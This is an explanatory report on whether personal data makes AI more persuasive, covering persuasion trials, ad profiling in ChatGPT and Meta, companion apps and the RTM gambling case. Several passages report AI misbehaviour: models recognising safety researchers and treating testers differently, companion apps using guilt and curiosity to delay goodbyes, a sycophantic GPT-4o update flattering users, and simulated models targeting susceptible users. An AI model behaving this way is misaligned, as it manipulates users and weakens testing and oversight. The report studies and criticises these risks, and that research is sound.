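Leading models already adjust to some users they recognise. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied how models behave when they infer that they are talking to a particular AI researcher or to someone from certain AI organisations. A model may infer this from an email address in its instructions or from writing style. Models including Claude Sonnet 5 could then be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests and report less confidence about their own behaviour. The effects varied between models and individuals, and they aren't evidence of manipulation.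 But they create a problem for safety testing, because a model may treat its testers differently from other users.

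## Experiments on whether personal data makes AI more persuasive

A chatbot that infers a lot about a user may not get any better at changing that user's mind. Researchers test whether personal data helps by giving a model facts about some randomly chosen people but not about others, then comparing how much the two groups change their views. The largest trial found that the data helped only slightly. There is much less evidence on the separate question of whether some people are easier to persuade than others, whatever the topic.

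### Persuasion profiles and personality-matched advertisements

Around 2010, Maurits Kaptein and Dean Eckles proposed the persuasion profile, a set of estimates of how well different influence strategies work on one person. Examples of such strategies are telling a shopper that a product is popular and warning that it has almost sold out. Their study *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion* exposed people to such strategies repeatedly to estimate each strategy's effect on each person. The effects varied widely. For many participants the estimate was negative, which suggests that the strategy put them off, although estimates for individuals are noisy and some of the negative ones may be due to chance.

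*Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting* describes an online shop that Kaptein later built, which learned a profile for each customer. It used Bayesian learning, which starts from a general estimate and adjusts it as evidence about the individual comes in. The shop earned more than a version that didn't adapt.

In an invented example, 5% of all shoppers buy after seeing each message, and the shop counts that rate as two purchases in 40 visits when it estimates how one shopper will respond. This shopper then sees the "almost sold out" message ten times and buys three times, and sees the "popular" message ten times without buying. The shop's estimates become (2 + 3) / (40 + 10) = 10% and (2 + 0) / (40 + 10) = 4%, so it mostly shows this shopper the "almost sold out" message from then on.

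Other researchers matched messages to people's personalities instead of their past responses. In 2017, Matz and colleagues published a field experiment on Facebook that reached more than 3.5 million people. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* reports that they tailored advertisements to extraversion or openness and found differences in what people bought.

Critics, including Eckles, objected that the experiment did not randomise who saw which advertisement. The researchers chose a target group for each one, but Facebook's software selected which members of the group saw it, and it favours people who seem likely to respond. If the software showed the matched advertisements to keener shoppers, those advertisements would have sold more even if personality made no difference.

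Later experiments controlled which advertisements each person saw. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* tested political advertisements matched to personality, and people judged the matched ones more persuasive. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* found that warnings did not remove the effect. But someone can find an advertisement persuasive without changing their opinion or vote.

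### Trials with language models

Language models make it easy to write a different message for each kind of person. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues had GPT-3 write pairs of iPhone advertisements, such as one for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone "reserved and quiet". In the first study, 120 people rated the paired advertisements against each other and filled in a Big Five personality questionnaire.

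With each additional standard deviation of extraversion, participants' preference shifted 0.40 standard deviations towards the extravert's advertisement. The equivalent shifts were 0.36 for openness and 0.29 for conscientiousness, while agreeableness had no significant effect. In a repeat with 471 people, the effects shrank to 0.29 for extraversion, 0.16 for openness and 0.20 for conscientiousness. They largely persisted even when participants knew that an AI had written the advertisements to suit different personalities.

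Matz and colleagues report that personalised messages had more influence than non-personalised ones across four studies with 1,788 people in total. The iPhone study is weaker evidence than this overall result suggests. Its participants compared two tailored advertisements, so it can't show that either would work better than a good general one. They also stated a preference instead of buying anything.

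Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) compared tailored messages with a general one in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. GPT-4 wrote short messages on four political issues during the experiment. Some participants got a message tailored to up to nine facts they had given about their demographics and politics. Others got one tailored to incorrect facts about them, or the best general message GPT-4 could write. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinions, compared with no message.

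| Issue | Tailored to the wrong facts | Tailored to the right facts | General message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.03 | 8.02 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 4.21 | 7.29 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 0.96 | 5.62 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.14 | 0.41 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 3.12 | 4.83 | 6.20 |

On average, correctly tailored messages did slightly worse than general ones, though the difference could be due to chance. Giving GPT-4 more facts didn't reliably help either. Messages tailored to the wrong profile had only half the effect of general ones, and this difference was statistically significant.

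Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have had a stereotyped picture of what people in each group believe. When Teeny and Matz warned against reading too much into the result, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that it doesn't show that personalisation is ineffective, because they had tested one model with one way of prompting it.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) recruited 900 people for *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a study of 600 short live debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

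Participants who faced GPT-4 with these facts had 81.2% higher odds of ending closer to their opponent's view than those who faced a human who did not have them. That comparison combines the effect of the data with the effect of debating an AI. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the effect of the data. This difference was significant in the original article (P = 0.04), but the team's *Author Correction* (2026) changed the result to P = 0.07, which is not significant by the usual standard.

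The corrected estimate is that the data raised the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% range from −2.9% to +127.6%. Suppose half the people who debate GPT-4 without the data end above a certain level of agreement. The best estimate is that 60% would if GPT-4 had the data, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 69%. The range is wide because each of the four kinds of debate took place only 150 times. Humans who received the same facts did no better than humans without them.

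A much larger study gives a clearer answer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults chatted with one of 19 models. The models tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways:

- They put the participant's initial opinion, and the reasons for it, into the model's instructions.
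- They trained models on conversations that came with the participants' opinions, reasons and nine facts such as age and party.
- They trained a second model on the same kinds of information to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion, then used it to choose among possible replies.

On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion, with a 95% range from 0.22 to 0.64. No method of personalisation added more than one point. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence, instead of only telling it to be as persuasive as it could, raised its effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points. Personalisation therefore added about a fifth as much as the better instruction did. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

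Other results from 2025 and 2026 broadly agree. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested charity appeals. Personalised appeals beat generic ones in one of its two studies, and appeals personalised for the wrong person did worst.

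A chatbot can also be very persuasive without a profile. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI using a general strategy of supplying information moved opinions by 12.9 points, compared with 7.3 for human persuaders. Pooling the published trials doesn't yet show how much personalisation adds. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only seven studies to combine, and only one involved personalisation. For political conversations, the best current estimate is still that personalisation adds about half a point.

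### Why the results differ

Like the personal prices in Pape and colleagues' puzzle game, tailored messages help only if the best choice differs from person to person:

gain from tailoring = average effect of each person's best message − average effect of the best single message

In an invented example, a campaign has two messages and two equally large groups of voters.

| Group | Opinion change from facts | Opinion change from a personal story |
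|---|---|---|
| A | 10 points | 6 points |
| B | 8 points | 9 points |

Sending facts to everyone moves opinions by an average of 9 points. Sending facts to group A and the story to group B moves them by 9.5 if the campaign identifies every voter's group correctly. If it guesses correctly only 70% of the time, the average falls to 8.75, which is worse than not tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts's results look much like this, with a strong general message and an unreliable guide to what would convince each person.

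The type of data may matter too. A personality score might predict better than age or education which advertisement someone will like. Tailoring may also help more with consumer products, since people want a phone for different reasons, while the best argument for a policy could be the same for nearly everyone. But Matz and colleagues also report benefits for political appeals about climate change, so the topic can't be the whole explanation. None of these trials varied both the topic and the type of data in a way that would separate their effects.

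The choice of comparison probably explains more. Hackenburg and Margetts's correctly tailored message on NATO was 4.7 points more persuasive than the wrongly tailored one, but 2.8 points less persuasive than the general message. If they had compared only matched and mismatched messages, as the iPhone study did, personalisation would have appeared to work.

Even without a profile, a model can adapt to someone during a conversation by using what they write. The gain of 0.43 points from having information about someone in advance therefore doesn't include everything a model can learn by talking to them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatting with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a message it had written. Part of that advantage may come from answering each person's own objections, though a chat also lasts longer and contains more information. Argyle and colleagues, however,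 found no clear advantage for interactive messages, so it isn't certain how much the conversation itself adds.

Researchers also measure different outcomes. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change what they donated. People may also prefer an advertisement without acting on it. Trials that measure real donations, or compare opinions before and after, therefore deserve more weight than trials that measure only trust or preference.

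### Whether some people are consistently easier to persuade

Personal data could be useful for choosing whom to target even if it doesn't help a model choose what to write. Suppose facts move one group of voters by 12 points and a story moves them by 8, while facts move a second group by 3 points and a story moves them by 2. Tailoring the message adds nothing, because facts work better for both groups. But a campaign that can contact only half the voters would get four times the effect by contacting the first group instead of the second.

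People differ in how much a single conversation changes their beliefs. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people to rate their belief after each message from GPT-5. The researchers sorted 84 of these records into two groups. In one group of 44 people, beliefs moved by an average of about 4 points out of 100, and in the other group of 40, they moved by about 44 points.

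The method always divides people into as many groups as the researchers ask for, so the results don't prove that there are two kinds of people. Each participant also had only one conversation, so someone whose opinion barely changed on whether social media makes people stupid might have changed their opinion a lot on another topic.

A questionnaire can predict some of the variation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of their answers with an AI adviser. The adviser argued for an assigned answer, which could be right or wrong. In three of the four experiments, participants also filled in a questionnaire measuring their susceptibility to persuasion.

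When the three experiments were combined, the adviser's success rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase on the scale. Within any single experiment, the link was weak and inconsistent. Most of the link came from need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. People with more of it were harder to persuade. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no better at resisting persuasion.

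The situation often mattered more than the person. Among people whose first answer was right, the adviser would persuade 82% of those who were 50% confident and 60% of those who were 90% confident, by the model's estimates. In one experiment, some participants learned after each conversation whether their answer was correct. On the last question, an adviser that had always been right persuaded 67% of them, while one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without that feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded 48%. The chance of being persuaded would differ by only about 8 percentage points between someone one standard deviation above average on the susceptibility scale and someone one standard deviation below.

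People can therefore become harder to persuade as they learn about the persuader. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) similarly reports that participants who stayed confident in a right answer while an AI argued for a wrong one complied less with the AI afterwards. They may have learned to distrust it, or they may have been more sceptical from the start. Jones and colleagues' evidence for learning is stronger because they randomly assigned the adviser's reliability.

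Basic demographics don't look like a dependable guide to who is easy to persuade. In the voice conversations of *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), the effects did not differ significantly by age or gender. Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailored messages worked better on people aged 46 or older, but this was one of several comparisons.

Researchers have also tried to predict how much individuals will change their minds. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice on subjects such as investing or loneliness. In some conversations, GPT-4o had hidden instructions to serve someone else's interests, for example by encouraging dependence on AI. Four language models then read each conversation and the person's initial rating of a related belief, and predicted how the person would rate that belief afterwards.

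The correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.38 and 0.46, clearly better than chance. But the most accurate model still had a typical error of about 20 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 22 for guessing the average change for everyone. Adding demographics and personality scores noticeably improved the correlation for only one of the four models.

The models could also read the person's replies, so they may have detected signs that the person was already changing their mind. This is much easier than identifying a persuadable person before the conversation starts, but a manipulative chatbot could still use those signs to decide when to press harder.

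### Testing the same people more than once

To show that persuadability is a lasting characteristic, researchers would have to try to persuade the same people on several unrelated topics, months apart. They would also need some occasions with no attempt at persuasion, because people's answers drift anyway. If ρ is the correlation between a person's responses on any two occasions, then the reliability of that person's average over n occasions is:

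nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is only 0.1, the reliability is 0.10 after one occasion, 0.53 after ten and 0.85 after fifty. A trait that barely shows in a single session could therefore become quite clear to a company that saw the same person every day. This is one reason why weak results from short experiments don't prove that nobody is consistently easier to persuade.

The closest thing to such a test is the dataset in *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026). It covers 770 Italian adults, who each had four weekly conversations with a language model and completed measures of personality and need for cognition. Researchers could use it to check whether the people who report changing their minds in the first week also do so in the fourth.

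But each person discussed the same topic every week, so it's impossible to tell from the data whether someone is easy to persuade or just has weak views on, say, climate change. Participants also rated how much their own opinion had changed, which they may have misjudged. The final sample was less than a third of the 2,644 people who registered, and those who stayed for all four weeks may differ from those who dropped out.

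### Learning from one person's responses

No published trial appears to have let a language model learn from one person's responses to persuasion over many encounters, as a game can learn from repeated offers. The description of *Talk2AI* doesn't mention the models learning between sessions. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants learned about the adviser, but the adviser did not build a profile of them. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which replies would persuade, but it learned from tens of thousands of conversations with different people. Any exceptions are most likely in health coaching and marketing, where researchers have long experimented with adaptive messages.

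Kaptein's shop did learn from individual customers, and its higher revenue shows that the approach can work even with simple, prewritten messages. A chatbot could try many more approaches and get much more detailed responses. The gain of 0.43 points is therefore not an upper limit on what a system with a long memory could achieve. Such a system could use a record of what has already worked on a person, rather than infer their views from those of people of a similar age and the same party.

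The extra gain could still be small. The best approach may be the same for most people, and those who notice the pressure may stop trusting the chatbot. The effect of a single conversation also fades considerably. The 12.9-point change in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* had fallen to 1.9 points at a follow-up, although Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of one model's effect remained after a month.

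To settle whether personal data makes an assistant more persuasive, a trial could randomly give each participant one of three versions to use for several months. The first would remember nothing about the participant's earlier responses, the second would use the participant's own record, and the third would use a stranger's. If the second version were more persuasive than the other two on new topics, the advantage would have to come from what it had learned about that person. The researchers would need informed consent and low-stakes topics, such as which of two equally good recipes to cook, because a successful trial would produce a system that had learned how to influence each participant.

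## Whether chat assistants have what games needed to profile people

A company doesn't need a special trial if its product already records how each person responds to influence. Many games do this because they meet five conditions at once:

- a lasting record of each person, such as the telemetry attached to a player's account
- repeated attempts at influence, such as a new offer every week
- a measured outcome, such as a purchase
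- a business goal tied to that outcome, usually revenue
- a system that acts differently for each person, such as software that gives one player easier boards

In 2026, general assistants such as ChatGPT and Meta AI meet all five conditions in their advertising, but only some of them in conversation. Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character, come closer to meeting all five in conversation.

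### A lasting record of each person

ChatGPT can save facts about a user as "memories" and refer to recent chats. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, it can also choose ads based on past chats, memories and which ads the user has hidden or clicked, if the user has personalised ads switched on. People can turn this off, delete their advertising data or open a Temporary Chat, which doesn't use memory or show ads.

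Facebook's privacy policy now covers people's prompts to its AI, the AI's replies, the actions people request and the feedback they give, according to *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025). It also covers what other people tell the AI about a user.

OpenAI also infers at least one personal attribute, age, from how people use ChatGPT, so that it can avoid showing ads to under-18s. It uses signals such as the times of day a person uses the service, their usage over time and the general topics they discuss. This is much like player modelling, although its purpose is to protect people.

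### Repeated attempts at influence

OpenAI began testing ads below ChatGPT's replies in the United States on 9 February 2026. By the end of August, the ads were available in more than 40 countries, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). A regular user of the free version could see many ads over a few months, much as a game player sees many offers.

In companion apps, the character itself can try to manipulate the user. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user says goodbye. Goodbyes are common enough for software to make use of them, appearing in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three sets of chat records, and more often in long conversations.

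The researchers tested six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations with each app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The researchers coded 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps as manipulative, with shares ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies accused the user of leaving too soon, and others hinted at a secret or claimed the companion would suffer. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies.

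Every test used a new account or a fresh chat, so the apps had information from only a few messages. The manipulative replies were default behaviour and didn't depend on a profile of the user.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and send a goodbye, then randomly varying its reply. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

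| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time, in seconds | Average extra messages | Intention to stop using the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
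| Claims to need the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The hint kept people talking by making them curious, while the more forceful replies often made them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters of participants repeated that they were leaving.

The hint kept people longest without making them significantly more likely to want to quit the app. A company that tested all five replies and kept the most profitable one would probably choose it, even if nobody there meant to manipulate anyone. The experiment measured minutes, so it doesn't show whether these replies keep people using an app for months.

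### A measured outcome

Chat companies that sell advertising can measure much the same outcome as a game shop. Advertisers can tell OpenAI when someone buys something or signs up on their websites. OpenAI's *Conversion-optimized Campaigns* explains that the system then optimises ads for that outcome, using each ad's "predicted conversion likelihood" to decide how much to bid for a place.

This prediction measures propensity, so the system may bid most for users who would have bought without the ad. Because OpenAI controls who sees each ad, it could easily measure responsiveness too by withholding ads from a random group of users.

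The conversation itself has a rougher measure, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and added these ratings as an extra reward signal, a score that training tries to raise. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also included changes to memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

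The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The results of OpenAI's usual tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update first seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

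In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy and to block a launch if a model behaved badly, even if users rated it well.

The episode supports the main idea of Williams and colleagues' simulations, that training on approval can teach a model to please people at their expense. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, so the ratings may have been only part of the cause. It also described a general change in the model and gave no evidence that the model singled out susceptible users.

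### A business goal tied to the outcome

OpenAI's advertising reached $1 billion in annualized revenue within 200 days. In most campaigns, advertisers now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as sales, so OpenAI has a financial reason to predict who will click or buy.

OpenAI's incentives in the conversation are weaker, partly by its own choice. It says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and don't influence the model's answers. It also promises not to optimise for time spent, which matters because ads appear below replies, so longer use creates more places to show them. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps that promise. The company also plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT, which could make the separation harder to maintain. Users can already message some advertisers through an ad.

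Meta (2025) announced in *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta* that, from 16 December 2025, it would use people's conversations with its AI to help select the posts and ads they see. Someone who chats about hiking might see ads for hiking boots. This kind of targeting relies on predicting people's interests, as ordinary advertising has long done.

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. De Freitas and colleagues point out that all of these benefit from longer use, which gives companies a reason to have their apps delay a user's goodbye. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, connects them with mobile games and cites a website that ranks those games by their manipulative designs. The website groups these designs into temporal, monetary, social and psychological patterns.

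### What the companies rule out

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) keep ads out of conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, serious mental distress or personal vulnerability, such as grief, loneliness or severe money problems. They also keep ads out of conversations about gambling and ban ads for betting, but they allow ads for digital games without real-money wagering or cash prizes. It is unclear whether social casinos qualify, because their players pay real money for chips but can't win any back.

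To follow these rules, OpenAI has to recognise when someone is vulnerable. Its safeguards check whether the person has disclosed a sensitive personal situation. A company with different aims could use the same check to decide whom to pressure.

The rules also apply to the conversation in which an ad would appear. On their own, they wouldn't stop something a lonely user wrote on Monday from affecting the ad below a cooking question on Tuesday.

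Meta says it doesn't use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show people ads. Loneliness, debt and gambling aren't on that list, although some conversations about them might count as health conversations.

Neither company's advertising rules govern the chatbots that other businesses put on their websites. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites research that found third-party chatbots on more than 10,000 sites, many of them for customer service. It studies the risk that the business itself gives its assistant a hidden goal, so that customers receive fluent advice that works against them.

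### A system that acts differently for each person

ChatGPT can show different ads to two people who ask the same question, because it can use their past chats to select ads. Advertisers can also choose "custom audiences" to include or exclude, according to OpenAI's instructions for creating campaigns.

Chat assistants can also respond differently to different users. Everyone who uses a particular model shares the same trained network, but memories saved about a user can change what it writes. OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it generally did. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, notes about each user were enough for one shared model to target the 2% of users who rewarded harmful replies.

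People in relationships with AI companions describe companions that adapt to them more closely. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had started such a relationship as young adults, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman said her Replika companion became more endearing as it learned about her. When she decided to delete the app after an exam, its farewell made her doubt the decision.

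Another participant used ChatGPT as a romantic partner. When he complained that he was tired of studying, ChatGPT replied that he might stop talking to it once his life improved, and he asked what was worrying it. This kind of appeal can also come from apps that aren't sold as companions.

In the most extreme case, a Character.AI chatbot threatened suicide when a user tried to end the relationship. Another user had based the chatbot on a mentally ill character from a book, so the threat may have come from that role rather than from a plan to retain customers.

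Chen and Hiniker recruited participants through online communities and by contacting people who had posted about their relationships, so the interviews don't show how common these experiences are. They also can't show whether any companion had learned which appeals worked on a particular person. A companion can make a message feel personal by remembering that someone has an exam on Friday, but to learn that guilt works better on that person than flattery, it needs a record of how they responded to each.

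### Games with AI characters

Some games now combine a detailed log of play with open-ended conversation. *AI-Native Games* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys 53 games and prototypes that depend on a generative model running during play. In many of them, players use their own words to question suspects, or they tell a story with the model.

In 11 of the 53 games, the main activity is influencing AI characters, for example by persuading, deceiving or charming them. The log of such a game would show which tactics a player likes to use, but not which tactics work on that player.

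Xu and colleagues warn that a game could also use a model to influence its player. The model could learn what the player likes, fears, avoids and buys. The game could then have a companion character press the player to return, make items scarce for that one person, or time cliffhangers to suit the player's weaknesses. The survey presents these as risks and doesn't name a game that does any of them. Only two of the 53 games centre on a long-term relationship with a character.

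How players pay could make a large difference to whether a company gains from keeping them talking. Every model reply costs the developer money, so some developers charge a subscription and others sell credits that players use up with each AI action. Under a flat subscription, a player who talks to a character all night costs the company more and brings in nothing extra that month. With credits, the company earns more if a character begs the player to stay and the player keeps sending messages.

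In *The AI Wave and the Reinvention of Game Discovery*, Madanamootoo (2026) proposes matching players to games by psychological profile and suggests that interactive fiction run by a language model could build the profiles without questionnaires.

Xu and colleagues think adapting to a player can be good, for example when it makes a game more accessible. They recommend letting players inspect and reset what a game remembers about them, refuse sensitive kinds of personalisation, and tell role-play apart from real attempts to persuade them.

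### Where the comparison with games is weak

Chats have no sign of success as clear as a purchase is for a game company. If someone spends an hour with an assistant on a job application, the conversation may have gone very well, or the assistant may have kept misunderstanding the request. Ratings don't show which happened, since they record only approval.

Many users also pay a flat monthly fee. OpenAI shows no ads on its Plus, Pro and business plans, so the main commercial outcome for a Plus subscriber is whether they renew. The company sees at most twelve of these decisions a year, and a loyal customer renews nearly every time, while a game player might respond to twelve offers in a few weeks.

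Free-form language also makes measurement harder. A game can show the same discount to 10,000 players and compare them with 10,000 who didn't get it. If an assistant words each appeal differently, nobody can measure the effect of a single message that way. The company would have to sort the messages into types, such as appeals to guilt or curiosity, and vary the types at random.

Developers also train assistants against some forms of manipulation. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy, which is one reason it treated the GPT-4o update as a failure even though early users had liked it. A game company, by contrast, would normally keep a new offer that did well in an A/B test. This training is imperfect, as the update showed, but the guidelines behind it give staff a standard other than revenue or ratings for judging a model.

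### Where chat could go further than games

People tell assistants things that a game company would have to guess. OpenAI says in its message to advertisers that users explain what they want, what matters to them and "the constraints they face". A game analyst might infer from telemetry that a player who opens the shop twice without buying is short of money, while a ChatGPT user may write that the rent is due and ask how to borrow $500. OpenAI's rules might keep ads out of that conversation, but the assistant would still have the information.

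An assistant can also tailor every sentence to one person, whereas a game usually chooses from a short list of offers. In the persuasion trials, personal data gave only a small advantage, but none of the systems tested had a long memory of each person.

People may also find it harder to notice or refuse an appeal from a character they are talking to than a discount in a game shop, which few would feel obliged to answer politely. In De Freitas and colleagues' sample of continued conversations, 42.8% of participants answered the manipulative goodbye politely, and one offered to talk again after 8 pm.

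### Whether any assistant scores its users' persuadability

No public evidence shows that a deployed chat assistant scores its users on how easy they are to persuade. The closest documented measure is OpenAI's prediction of who will buy after seeing an ad. *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, the company's guide for advertisers, says the system selects ads by "expected relevance and outcomes", but it doesn't describe ranking people by how much an ad would change their behaviour.

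The lack of public evidence is only modestly reassuring, because companies rarely publish details of such models. Papaya's internal records about its bots, for example, came out through a lawsuit. Still, there is no comparable evidence against any chat company, and for the reasons above, a persuadability score would be hard to build from ordinary conversations.

An assistant could also exploit differences between people without anyone scoring how persuadable they are. Williams and colleagues' models did this after training only on ratings, so an investigator who searched a company's database for a "persuadability" column would have missed it.

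Outsiders can look for signs in the replies instead. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* treats this as a classification problem for an auditor who can't see inside the system, and introduces a test set of 15 models. An auditor could send the same question from many accounts, half with a history of messages about feeling lonely and half without, and compare the advice. For advertising, the company's own records of any randomised tests would be more useful, especially if they showed whether the company uses the results to decide who sees the next ad.

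## Consent rules, disclosure and other limits on profiling

A British gambler, whom the courts call RTM, used his right under data protection law to request the records that the betting company Sky Betting & Gaming held on him. After receiving them, he sued the company in a case that tested whether consent rules protect people from profiling that harms them. Governments have also made companies publish odds, restricted some sales methods and banned certain uses of AI.

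### What Sky Betting knew about RTM

RTM gambled compulsively on Sky Betting's sites from early 2017. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1428* (2026) reports that the company suspended his account for safer-gambling reasons in late 2018 or early 2019. The Guardian's *UK betting giants under fire for ads targeting at-risk gamblers* (2025) reports that he lost £46,000. In 2017 and 2018 the company sent him at least 1,389 marketing emails with free bets and other offers, and he often deposited money as a direct result. It labelled him a "high-value" customer and was keen to win him back when he stopped playing.

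Computer Weekly's *High Court* reports that the company kept about 500 constantly updated data points on each customer. Analysts used them to build propensity models. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against 'parasitic' online ad profiling* describes some of these models. One estimated how likely people who bet on sport outside matches were to bet during matches too, and the marketing team used it to predict who would be receptive to encouragement. Another flagged customers with "abnormally high activity" on a product so that the company could improve its offers to them.

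The model of betting during matches predicts propensity, but the marketing team used it as a guide to responsiveness. The company also tracked how customers reacted to its marketing, in what the High Court called "something of a continuous feedback loop". This tracking comes closer to measuring responsiveness, but it cannot replace a randomised test.

Sky Betting also had a system for cutting off marketing to people at high risk, but it never flagged RTM. The judge found that the system's financial triggers were too high for someone on his income ever to reach, even if he gambled all the money he could find. The company's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be those most at risk. The case concerns one man, but it is firmer evidence than the surveys that selecting customers by their spending can pick out someone whom the spending harms.

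The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data regulator, reprimanded Sky Betting in 2024 for using advertising cookies without consent for seven weeks in early 2023. Computer Weekly reports that the ICO found no evidence that the company deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers.

### Whether an addict can consent

British law requires consent for advertising cookies and for direct marketing. Sky Betting argued that RTM had consented by clicking buttons and ticking boxes. In January 2025, Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled that he had not given valid consent. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025), she considered what RTM had actually understood, how far the decision was his own, and whether the company could prove that he had consented. He had clicked "accept and close" without reading the terms, and she held that his gambling problem had impaired his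 ability to choose freely. She stressed that her decision was confined to his circumstances and that period.

The Court of Appeal overturned her ruling on 21 April 2026. According to the summary of the Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), a company has to show that a person signified agreement by a statement or other clear action, and that this indication was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. These are all objective questions about what passed between the person and the company. The company doesn't have to prove what was in the person's mind, and whether the person was vulnerable is irrelevant for this purpose.

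Suppose two customers tick the same clearly worded box to receive offers. One reads it and wants the offers, while the other is in the middle of a losing run and ticks whatever will let him place another bet. A court following Collins Rice's approach could find that only the first had consented, but under the Court of Appeal's approach both have.

*Consent is objective, not subjective* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains the practical reason for the ruling. If consent required a truly autonomous decision, no company could ever be sure it had obtained consent. This argument is strong, since a company can't know why someone ticks a box on its website. But the ruling also means that a consent box gives an addict no more protection than anyone else. Sky Betting and the ICO had both suggested a middle course, in which it would matter whether the company knew, or should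 have known, about the gambling problem, but the court rejected this too.

The court also criticised how the judge reached her decision. *Court of Appeal overturns landmark data protection ruling*, an account by another law firm, CMS, reports that her test was "entirely of the judge's own devising" and that Sky Betting had no fair chance to answer it. RTM had opted in to marketing on 26 July 2017, probably by ticking a box. Sky Betting had used cookie data for advertising on other platforms, but not for the emails he complained about.

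The appeal judges held that Collins Rice was wrong to treat the profiling as necessarily unlawful, because her conclusion depended on her mistakes about consent and cookies, but they did not declare the profiling lawful.

### What the Court of Appeal left open

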